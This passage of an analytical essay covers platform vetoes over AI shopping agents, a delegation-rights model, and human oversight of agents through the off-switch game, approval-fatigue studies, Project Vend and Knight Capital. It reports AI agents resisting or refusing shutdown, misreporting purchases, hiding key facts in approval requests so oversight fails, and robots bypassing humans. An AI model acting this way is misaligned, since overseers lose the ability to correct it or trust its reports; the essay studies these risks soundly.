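Ten days later Amazon began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes a popup telling shoppers that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Meta had declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse. Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

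Amazon argues publicly that an app which buys things for people should operate openly and respect a seller's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. This is reasonable, since businesses generally get to choose whom they deal with, and a restaurant has a fair grievance when it gets complaints about cold food delivered by a driver it never hired. But the shopper already has an Amazon account and could place the same order by hand, so Amazon is refusing only the way the order is placed.

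The contract between a platform and its user may not specify whether a person has to do the clicking. That leaves a gap of the kind Grossman and Hart had in mind, and someone has to fill it. Amazon wrote its own terms, and they cover agents. A platform that can rewrite its terms whenever something new appears has most of the benefit of a residual control right, at least over customers who would find it hard to shop elsewhere.

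### Three parties and a veto

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should have this right. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have an automated proxy do what the holder may already do by hand. The proxy acts in the holder's name and within the limits of the account, and the holder must be able to withdraw permission. The right doesn't extend to scraping, bypassing security checks or ignoring traffic limits.

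Their model extends the two-party investment model to a user, an agent provider and a platform. Each invests before they bargain. The user sets up tasks and learns to monitor the agent, the provider adapts the agent to the platform, and the platform works on log-ins, fraud prevention and reliability. If the three cooperate, the value they create is

V = B · i_U^α_U · i_A^α_A · i_P^α_P

where each i is one party's investment, each α measures how much that investment matters, and B sets the scale. Because the terms multiply, each party's investment is worth more when the others invest too. Automation also causes expected harm, such as fraud, privacy leaks or overloaded servers, equal to

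K = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁ · i_A)

Here ρ₀ is the harm if the provider invests nothing, and ρ₁ measures how quickly its investment reduces the harm. The three parties share V − K.

The three parties share it according to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each party's payoff is the average of what it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over all six possible orders.

In an invented example, a manufacturer is the user, a procurement company provides the agent, and a parts marketplace is the platform. Together they can make 60, but none of them can make anything alone. The manufacturer and the marketplace can make 24 without the agent, by ordering parts by hand. The procurement company and the marketplace can make 12 without the manufacturer, perhaps by building an assistant into the site.

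Under platform control, the marketplace can block the agent, so the manufacturer and the procurement company make nothing without the marketplace's cooperation. Under user control, they still make 18 without it, because the agent can keep working in the account, though less effectively.

The procurement company adds nothing in the two of six orders where it joins first, and 36 in the two where it joins last. In one of the other orders it joins the marketplace and adds 12. In the other it joins the manufacturer and adds 0 under platform control or 18 under user control. Its average contribution across the six orders is therefore 14 under platform control and 17 under user control.

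| Party | Payoff under platform control | Payoff under user control |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 20 | 23 |
| Procurement company | 14 | 17 |
| Marketplace | 26 | 20 |

The veto is worth 6 to the marketplace, which never has to use it.

### Why a veto discourages investment

In this model, a party gets back a third of what its investment adds to the three-way total, plus a sixth of what the investment adds to each pair that includes the party. The veto removes one of those pairs.

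Suppose the procurement company can spend 5 on teaching its agent to read the marketplace's technical data sheets. This adds 12 to the value all three parties can create together and 9 to what the agent and the manufacturer can create without the marketplace, but nothing to the other pairs. Under user control, the procurement company gets back 5.5 (4 plus 1.5), so it invests. Under platform control it gets back only 4, so it doesn't, and the three parties together miss out on a net gain of 7. The same applies to the manufacturer when it considers spending time on instructions for the agent.

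User control only partly solves the problem, because the provider still gets back less than half of the value it adds. Many worthwhile investments won't happen under either regime.

If the procurement company spends 2 on a safety check that prevents expected harm of 4, it gets back only a third of that benefit, or about 1.3. It therefore skips the check, even though the check is worth twice what it costs. Zhang and Xu conclude that unconditional user control leads to too little spending on safety, because the provider pays the full cost of a precaution but gets only part of the benefit.

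That is true, but their formulas give the provider the same third under platform control, so the veto doesn't make it care more about harm. The provider invests less overall under platform control, which makes expected harm slightly higher. The basic model therefore gives no safety argument for letting platforms exclude agents. Such an argument has to come from something the model leaves out, such as a platform's ability to spot a dangerous agent and block only that one.

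The model is also too optimistic about harm to third parties. Zhang and Xu say that K includes this harm, but they subtract all of it from the amount that the user, provider and platform share. Harm to the waterworks would not reduce that amount, so the procurement company would gain nothing by preventing it.

### Certified delegation

Zhang and Xu propose a compromise in which a regulator or certifier publishes a maximum level of expected harm. User control protects an agent that meets this standard, so the platform can't refuse it merely for being automated. The platform keeps its veto over agents that fail. Zhang and Xu call this a conditional allocation of residual control because who has the right to decide depends on whether the agent meets the standard.

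The paper simulates the three regimes with parameters chosen to show how the model works. The provider's investment mattered most to output (α_A = 0.30), followed by the platform's (0.25) and the user's (0.20). Without the platform's cooperation, an agent under user control worked at a quarter of full effectiveness. The harm figures below come from applying the paper's formula to each level of investment.

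| Regime | Provider's investment | Expected harm | Total welfare | Shortfall from the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | 1.01 | 0.050 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User control | 1.08 | 0.047 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation, at the best standard | 1.96 | 0.030 | 9.86 | 9.5% |

The best possible welfare total is 10.90. These totals follow from the stated parameters, but some other entries in the published table, including the best-case investments, do not.

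Zhang and Xu say repeatedly that all these figures are illustrations, not estimates, and they didn't fit the parameters to any real platform. Certification raises welfare by 0.87 compared with user control, but only about 0.02 of that comes from lower harm. The rest arises because the model uses a single variable, i_A, for investment in both usefulness and safety, so a safety standard that forces the provider to invest more also forces it to build a better product. In reality, a company could spend the money on audit logs without making the agent any better at choosing seals.

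The best standard is also stricter than the provider would voluntarily meet. It requires nearly twice the investment the provider would make under user control, and Zhang and Xu accept that providers may need subsidies or lower access fees to comply. The welfare total doesn't include the cost of running the certification scheme.

Platform control does better in a separate exercise, in which Zhang and Xu raise the starting level of harm from 0.15 to 0.50 and assume that under user control only 15% of the provider's investment goes towards security. User control is then better in 54% of the combinations they tried, and platform control in 46%. The choice therefore depends heavily on how much providers neglect safety when nobody can exclude them, which Zhang and Xu assume rather than explain.

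Other results held up better when the assumptions changed. Providers invested less under platform control in all 14 variants of the model, and certification beat both alternatives in 13 of them.

### A messaging account is different

Zhang and Xu motivate the model with two disputes, one between Amazon and Perplexity and the other involving WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and Doubao, an AI assistant from ByteDance. They treat both as types of situation and take no position on who was right.

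WeChat has a better argument for excluding agents than Amazon does, because a shopping agent mostly handles its own user's information. An agent inside a messaging account can summarise conversations, draft replies and organise contacts. The friends who wrote the messages have not agreed to this, even if the account holder has. They may also want to know whether a reply came from a person.

The simulations reflect this only weakly. In the shopping scenario, which Zhang and Xu scale to a market worth $50 billion a year, user control beats platform control by $0.52 billion, and certification adds another $2.80 billion. In the messaging scenario, scaled to $30 billion, user control beats platform control by only $0.07 billion, and certification adds $1.05 billion. The dollar amounts depend on the chosen scale and are not estimates for the real companies. Even a slight advantage for user control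 is hard to believe for private messages, and it probably arises because the model makes the harm so small. K does not obviously include a friend's embarrassment at having a machine read a private conversation.

### Who should do the certifying?

Platforms know their own systems best. They can see which agents overload their servers, recognise fraud and act quickly. But a platform that certifies its competitors can use safety requirements to slow them down. A government certifier has less reason to do this, but it may take months to respond to a weakness that attackers exploit within days. Zhang and Xu lean towards independent auditors under public supervision where the platform competes with the agents, and would leave low-risk cases to the platforms.

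Independent auditors help only if they check the companies they certify, which TRUSTe often didn't. An auditor that agent companies pay and can replace has a reason to pass them.

Any certifier will make mistakes, because it can measure an agent's risk only roughly. Zhang and Xu show that a certifier that wants to be confident in a pass has to set a stricter standard in practice. If the limit is 10 and the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an agent must have a true risk of about 8.4 or less to have a 95% chance of passing.

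How strict a platform's test for agents should be depends on the loss from each kind of error. Imagine 90 safe agents worth 2 each and 10 unsafe ones that would each do damage of 30. A lenient test wrongly refuses 9 safe agents and admits 1 unsafe one, for a loss of 18 plus 30, or 48. A strict test refuses 18 safe agents and admits no unsafe ones, for a loss of 36. The strict test is better here, but if an unsafe agent did damage of only 15, the lenient test would be better, with a loss of 33. A single standard for comparing kettles and sending private messages would therefore be wrong for at least one of them. Zhang and Xu want standards to vary by task, with appeals for agents that fail and suspension for agents that pass and then misbehave.

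### Can a competitor be trusted to refuse only on safety grounds?

A platform probably should not be free to shut out an agent that its user has authorised, because a platform with its own assistant gains from refusing safe agents too. Suppose an outside agent brings a marketplace 3 a month in extra sales, but costs it 1 in fraud checks and 4 in lost advertising. The marketplace loses 2 a month by admitting the agent, and can truthfully cite fraud as a reason for refusing. If the agent's developer eliminated the fraud risk, the marketplace would still lose 1 a month, so it would still want to refuse.

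Amazon's objections to Muse also mix security concerns with other complaints. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' log-in details, while Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. An outside auditor could settle both points. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, so people see products that aren't tailored to their history. Some shoppers may miss those recommendations, but bypassing them is not a safety problem, and an agent that does so could still pass every security test.

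Amazon's security concerns may still be sincere. A retailer has good reason to worry about software that holds its customers' passwords, and it will get the complaints if something goes wrong. The Ninth Circuit was unconvinced by the concerns about Comet, but it was judging a preliminary record and had not audited the software. Outsiders cannot tell a platform's motive from the refusal alone.

Zhang and Xu would therefore require platforms to record technical reasons for each refusal, set time limits on emergency suspensions, and let the agent's provider fix the fault and apply again. Platforms would also have to treat outside agents no worse than their own. A platform could still hide its motive, but it would find a pretext harder to maintain. If Muse identified itself and passed an audit of how it stores passwords, and Amazon still refused it access, Amazon would have to give another reason.

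Certification would also give agents a reason to identify themselves. At the moment, an agent that does so is easier to block. A certified agent would gain protected access by identifying itself, and the platform could more easily notice when something went wrong.

A platform's veto is a poor safeguard for outsiders, because the platform may profit from what harms them. The parts marketplace earns a commission on every seal, so it has little reason to stop an agent that is buying up the region's supply. Requiring a certificate wouldn't necessarily stop the agent either, since it could meet all the requirements that Zhang and Xu list, which cover privacy, server load, authorisation, record-keeping, security and liability, and still leave the waterworks without seals. The marketplace could still limit every customer to 500 seals, whether a person or an agent places the order. That rule would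 be compatible with certified delegation, since it doesn't single out agents, and it would help the waterworks more than a ban on automation that the marketplace didn't want to enforce.

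## When does a right to override give real control?

A right to override an AI agent gives real control only if the person who holds it learns of a bad decision in time and knows enough to recognise it as bad. Suppose the pump manufacturer runs its own buying agent instead of using a procurement company. The head of purchasing can cancel any order, change the agent's instructions or switch it off. On the Friday after the flood, the agent sends the head 140 orders to approve, including one for the untested seals. The head approves that order after four seconds, which is too short to check whether the seals have been tested.

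### Formal and real authority

In economists' terms, the head had formal authority over the seals and the agent had real authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws this distinction and traces real authority to information. In its model, a principal and a subordinate can choose one of several projects, or none. All the projects look alike to anyone who hasn't studied them, and some would be disastrous, so nobody picks one blindly. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. Each can raise their probability by working harder.

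An informed principal picks their own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, the subordinate recommends a project and the principal accepts it, because that is better than doing nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore decides in practice with probability

(1 − E)e

The head of purchasing has every formal right over all the orders. If the head is informed about an order with probability 0.1 and the agent with probability 0.9, the agent decides 81% of the orders and the head decides 10%. Neither knows enough to act on the other 9%.

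The principal's payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB − cost of E

and the subordinate's is

E·βb + (1 − E)·e·b − cost of e

Here B is what the principal gets from their favourite project, and b is what the subordinate gets from theirs. The numbers α and β, between 0 and 1, measure how well each side's favourite suits the other. If α is 1, the principal loses nothing when the subordinate decides. If α is close to 0, a principal who uses the right to decide on only one order in ten gets little from the other nine.

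Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgent decisions and having several superiors among the things that give subordinates more real authority. They were writing about human employees, but an AI agent that submits 140 orders on a Friday afternoon creates both overload and urgency by itself.

### Does close supervision discourage software?

In this model, supervision takes the principal's time and also gives a subordinate who expects to be overruled less reason to gather information. The subordinate's benefit from a small increase in e is proportional to (1 − E)b, which shrinks as the principal becomes better informed.

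As an invented example, suppose b is 10, B is 100, α is 0.8, and the subordinate's effort costs 5e². The subordinate then chooses e = 1 − E.

| | E | e | Principal decides | Subordinate decides | Neither knows enough | Value to principal, before the cost of supervising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light supervision | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% | 74.8 |
| Close supervision | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 70.0 |
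| Close supervision, subordinate's effort unchanged | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 86.0 |

A principal who supervises closely makes five times as many decisions but ends up worse off, because the subordinate puts less effort into finding good projects. If α were 0.5, close supervision would be the better choice, at 62.5 against 50.5. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that, paradoxically, a principal in this model may gain by staying uninformed, since this amounts to a believable promise not to interfere.

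The result seems to apply only weakly to software. A buying agent that compares forty suppliers when nobody is watching will compare forty when the head of purchasing checks every order, unless someone changes its instructions. When supervision doesn't change how much the agent searches, the last row of the table applies, and supervising an agent is worth more than supervising a person. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that economists' models of delegation only partly fit AI agents. The models assume a subordinate whose interests the principal must align through incentives, whereas the worry with an AI agent is that it has picked up dispositions that differ from what the principal wants.

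The discouragement could still affect the people who develop the agent. An engineer has less reason to spend a week teaching it about rubber if the head overrules it anyway.

The principal's side of the model carries over better. For the head of purchasing, a small increase in E is worth (1 − αe)B per unit. With the numbers above, raising E by 0.1 is worth 6 when the agent is informed half the time, but only 2.8 when it is informed 90% of the time. As the agent gets better, the head gains less from keeping up with the market for seals. A head who stops reading suppliers' data sheets because the agent is usually right is acting sensibly, but is also giving up real authority.

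### The off-switch game

Aghion and Tirole assume that an informed principal's order takes effect. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask whether a machine would let a human switch it off. A machine with a goal can have a reason to resist even without a survival instinct, because it usually can't achieve that goal while it is off.

In the game, a robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

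Suppose the untested seals have a 70% chance of being good, which is worth +10 to the manufacturer, and a 30% chance of being bad, which is worth −20 because it has to replace them in every pump. Buying at once has an expected value of 7 − 6, or 1. If the agent waits for a head of purchasing who knows whether the seals are good, the head approves good seals and blocks bad ones, so waiting has an expected value of 7. The gain of 6 is the expected loss that the head prevents.

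An agent that shares the head's goals has its own reason to leave the switch alone, because it can learn from the head's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

A robot has reason to defer to a human only if it is uncertain. A robot that is sure the seals are fine gains nothing by asking, and loses if there is any chance that the head will wrongly refuse. The human's competence also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch.

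If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution, both conditions fit into one formula. The gain from waiting is

σ²·S − |μ|·C

where μ is the robot's average estimate and σ² its variance. S measures how strongly the human's approval responds to what the action is really worth, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. For someone who approves everything, S and C are both zero, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. For someone who approves and refuses at random, S is zero but C is not, so the robot does better to bypass them.

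Designers can't solve this by making an agent unsure about everything, because an agent that knows too little about what people want is of little use to them. The game also covers only one decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information, whereas a buying agent can also look up a data sheet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, look for the answer elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

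### When waiting stops paying

People make mistakes, and asking them takes time. Let h be the probability that the head makes the wrong call, and c the cost of the delay, which the original game leaves out. Wrongly refusing good seals costs 10 in 70% of cases, and wrongly approving bad ones costs 20 in 30%, so waiting is worth

7 − 13h − c

Since buying at once is worth 1, waiting pays only while 13h + c is less than 6.

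| Chance the head is wrong (h) | Value of waiting if delay is free | Delay cost at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Waiting never pays |

Competition on speed raises c, the cost of waiting. In the rush for seals, this cost comes mainly from the risk that somebody else may buy them first. If the head is wrong one time in ten and there is a 20% chance that the seals sell while the head is reading, the delay costs a fifth of 5.7, or 1.1, and the agent should still ask. If rival pump makers let their agents buy without asking, the chance might rise to 90%. The delay would then cost 5.1, and the manufacturer would do better if its agent didn't ask.

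The head can judge rubber as well as before, but rivals have made that judgement more expensive to use. Each pump maker that drops its approval step makes it harder for the others to keep theirs. This has gone much further in automated trading, where losses can build up before anyone has read the first alert.

The manufacturer can also lower c by arranging a right to cancel. If the wholesaler accepts cancellations until Monday, the agent can reserve the seals at once and the head can review the reservation after the weekend. This right is often cheap to arrange for a purchase, but it isn't available for a payment that nobody can reverse.

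### Who informs the human?

In the basic off-switch game, the human knows what the action is worth, but the head of purchasing knows mainly what is in the approval request, which the agent wrote. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use this difference to connect the two models. They suggest reading the off-switch game as a model of both whether a robot would disable its switch and whether it has any incentive to share the information a human needs to use the switch.

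An agent can make the switch useless without tampering with it, by leaving important information out of its requests. For example, "2,000 seals, correct size, in stock, delivery Monday" is accurate but omits the type of rubber. If the head approves every request like that, waiting for approval is worth 1 − c, which is less than the value of having no approval step.

An agent that shares the head's aims would mention the rubber, because an informed decision is worth 7. But suppose the agent's developer trained it mainly to complete orders on time. A refusal would then count as a failure, so the agent does better with a short request. Even if nobody programs it to deceive, training could favour short requests because people approve them more often.

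The number of approval requests is a poor measure of how much control a company has over an agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider treating an agent's willingness to ask as a sign that its goals match its principal's, since a misaligned agent loses more from human intervention. But they note that an agent could ask constantly about minor decisions and make important ones without asking.

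The manufacturer can get the facts without relying on the agent, for instance by having the wholesaler send data sheets straight to an engineer. This raises E but adds to the delay.

### How well do people review agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to step in when the machine fails. For AI agents, they add "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve.

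*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and its evidence varies in strength. Some of it is developers' own accounts of losing concentration, and some is brain recordings of people writing essays with a chatbot, a task very different from approving orders. A study of endoscopists by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) is more relevant because it examined whether doctors who were used to working with AI had lost skill, but it was observational.

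The largest direct test is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In Claude Code, an agent writes software and asks the user's permission before it runs commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more other requests.

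Anthropic was about to make the automated check the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and a developer might take more care with a real project. But real users don't seem very careful either. They approve 97% of permission requests, and 62% have at some point switched the requests off or set the tool to run commands without them. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is partly to be expected.

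To apply these figures to the earlier example, suppose the head of purchasing approves 97% of good orders and blocks 13.6% of bad ones. Waiting for the head is worth 1.6 before subtracting any loss from delay, compared with 1 for buying at once. If the head blocks only 5% of bad orders by late afternoon, waiting is worth 1.1, and almost any delay eliminates the benefit. A reviewer who blocked 89% of bad orders, and refused no more good ones than the head, would make waiting worth 6.1. Approving software commands is different from approving orders for seals, so this example shows only how quickly a formal right can lose its value.

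People also miss mistakes without realising it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in a third of the tasks, failed a visible check in another third, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the rest. The instructions warned that passing the check did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed one.

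A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. Eleven tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty.

Most of the signs a company could monitor were of little use. Confidence, heart rate and typing speed didn't distinguish reviewers who caught a defect from those who missed it. Those who caught it took nearly twice as long, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, and spent more of that time not typing. A manager who rewarded reviewers for looking busy would favor those who missed the defect.

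Programming skill helped people fix the hidden defects, but experience with AI agents made no difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%. This supports Aghion and Tirole's emphasis on information. It also gives the manufacturer a reason to worry about who will be able to head purchasing in ten years if nobody learns the job by buying seals.

There is some evidence that people can get better at overseeing agents. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their first-round results, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though their confidence was no better calibrated. Mitchell and colleagues, however, question whether users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and expects the user to authorise them.

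Human involvement can still improve results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites several systems in which a person steering an agent did better than the agent working alone. In those systems people contribute preferences and context, as an engineer who knew about the rubber would, rather than just clicking "approve" 140 times.

Careless approvals can also do lasting damage because developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate their systems. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired reviewers approve whatever is short and confident, training may produce agents that write that way more often. This would lower E further without anyone deciding that it should. They describe this as a possibility and don't claim to have observed it.

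### Deciding before the agent acts

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Users are well placed to judge whether a plan is what they wanted, but to judge a command they have to spot a danger in a line of code. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that users reject the right ones.

Experienced developers already do much of their oversight in advance. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them and found four kinds of oversight work: setting controls beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Mitchell and colleagues report from the same interviews that developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, which can mislead them if the agent departs from the plan.

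Baum and colleagues argue that oversight should rely more on this early work. In their example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If the leader approves each reply, there is little point in having the agent, but a monthly look at the totals would miss a confidential result sent to a journalist. They propose that the leader set rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, let the agent act within them, then inspect what it did and revise the rules.

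For the manufacturer, one such rule might be that the agent must ask before it changes any material that touches drinking water. The rule would stop order 93 and let the other 139 through, and the head could spend ten minutes on the seals instead of four seconds. But somebody has to think of the rule before the flood. A general instruction to ask about anything unusual covers more cases, but it lets the agent decide what is unusual, which returns to the agent much of the real authority that the rule was supposed to secure.

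A company could also extend an agent's authority gradually. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) describes an organisation that acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and that of an established method, and changes the weight as evidence comes in. If the agent recommends 2,000 seals, the old stock formula gives 1,000, and the agent's weight is 0.6, the manufacturer orders 1,600. In simulations, this approach did better than five simpler policies, except when the AI was persistently poor. In that case, a rule that quickly returned to the established method did best. Dixon also tested the approach on past market data, but not in a working organisation. It suits quantities better than choices like the one over rubber, because two materials can't be averaged.

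The manufacturer still can't tell from any of this whether the head is paying attention. It could test this the way airport security does, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in agents' output in the same way. The manufacturer could slip in an order for the wrong rubber once a fortnight, and give the head a break or fewer orders to check if the head failed to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the results against the people they test.

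### Can another agent hold the override right?

If an automated check catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 14%, one option is to give the override right to software. Anthropic tried something like this in a small shop in its San Francisco office, run by Claudius, an agent based on its Claude models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of the experiment, in which Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put Claudius under a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius had to ask Cash to approve financial decisions.

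Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. But Cash, the chief executive, approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credit doubled, and both cost the shop more than a discount would. The shop began to make money, possibly despite Cash's decisions.

Anthropic attributes part of the problem to the two agents running on the same model and sharing its blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, neither agent objected. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

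Shared blind spots limit what a supervisor can catch. Suppose a buying agent makes 10 bad purchases in every 1,000. A supervisor that catches 90% of them, whatever their cause, leaves 1. But if 8 of the 10 come from a misunderstanding about rubber that the supervisor shares, it can catch at most the other 2, however carefully it checks.

The automated check in Claude Code has a narrower job than Cash, the shop's chief executive, had. It looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Unlike the check, Cash had sales targets to meet, and it discussed strategy at length with Claudius, the agent it supervised, sometimes all night. Written procedures helped the shop more than Cash did. Claudius's quotes became more realistic once it had to check prices and delivery times before replying to a customer.

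The models in *Project Vend* date from 2025, and Andon Labs has since gone further. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson describes shops and cafés where a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages. He says no human makes the decisions. But he is describing his own company's product, and in a live test one of its agents recorded items as bought when they weren't.

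Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, and in that live test the agent refused when a journalist asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. But the journalist was in effect a customer, and a shop can't operate reliably if any customer can close it by asking. An agent therefore has to recognise who holds the right to shut it down, as well as obey them.

An AI supervisor can use an override right, but somebody else decides whether it keeps that right. When an employee convinced Claudius that a colleague had won an election for chief executive, the people running the project had to take control back and return it to Cash, the AI supervisor. They could do so because they ran both agents. They had also never given Claudius a way to pay for its purchases, so a person had to complete every order. If the procurement company ran both the buying agent and its supervisor,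 the manufacturer would have neither safeguard.

The human at the top now has to judge whether the supervisor is doing its job, which is one step further removed from checking the seals. Claude Code deals with this partly by going back to asking the user if its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. With the same arrangement, the manufacturer's head of purchasing might get one question on a Friday instead of 140, and would have time to think about it, but might not have looked at a seal for a year.

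## What do automated trading and smart contracts show about stopping machines in markets?

Software has made binding deals between separate parties for decades on stock exchanges and for about ten years on blockchains, and in both places people have had to stop it quickly. These cases suggest that a right to stop the software is most useful when the stop works automatically, from outside the faulty software, and before a deal becomes final. Sometimes nobody holds such a right, because programmers can publish software on a blockchain that no one, including them, can switch off.

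### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a feature it had stopped using in 2003. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described what happened that morning in a settlement with Knight, which neither admitted nor denied the findings.

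According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault was in Knight's router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, had relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was filled. Knight retired Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

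In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at retail investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed one. Nobody checked, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

From about 8:01 on the morning of the failure, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was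 left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

Knight owned the router and employed everyone who worked on it, so it had the right to stop the orders. Senior staff also saw the trouble early, as positions piled up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy, adding to the delay of human review.

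Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the router ran. Disconnecting it would have interrupted at least 1% of all US share trading, which may be why nobody did so immediately.

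Knight already had a better way to stop trading in another part of its business, where software automatically halted some of one trading group's strategies when losses passed a limit.

In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the failure had already cost the company, in the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013).

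### A switch the customer can't touch

Only members can trade directly on an exchange, so a hedge fund uses a broker's identifier to trade there. By 2010 some brokers were letting customers send orders straight to exchanges under that identifier with no checks, a practice known as naked access. The broker was legally responsible for trades that it might not see. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

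The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires the broker to check every order before it reaches the exchange. The broker must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. It must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control". It can hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the final client better, but it can't hand over the financial limits. The broker stays responsible even for the checks it hands over.

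In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff interpret exclusive control strictly. Only the broker may adjust a limit during the day, and it can't share that power even with a sister company. The broker may buy the software if the seller is independent of the customer and the broker hasn't relied only on the seller's word that it works.

The Market Access Rule removes one control right from the kind of private bargain that Grossman and Hart modelled. A broker might agree to sell a hedge fund faster access without checks, but the rule forbids the deal because the losses could spread to people outside it.

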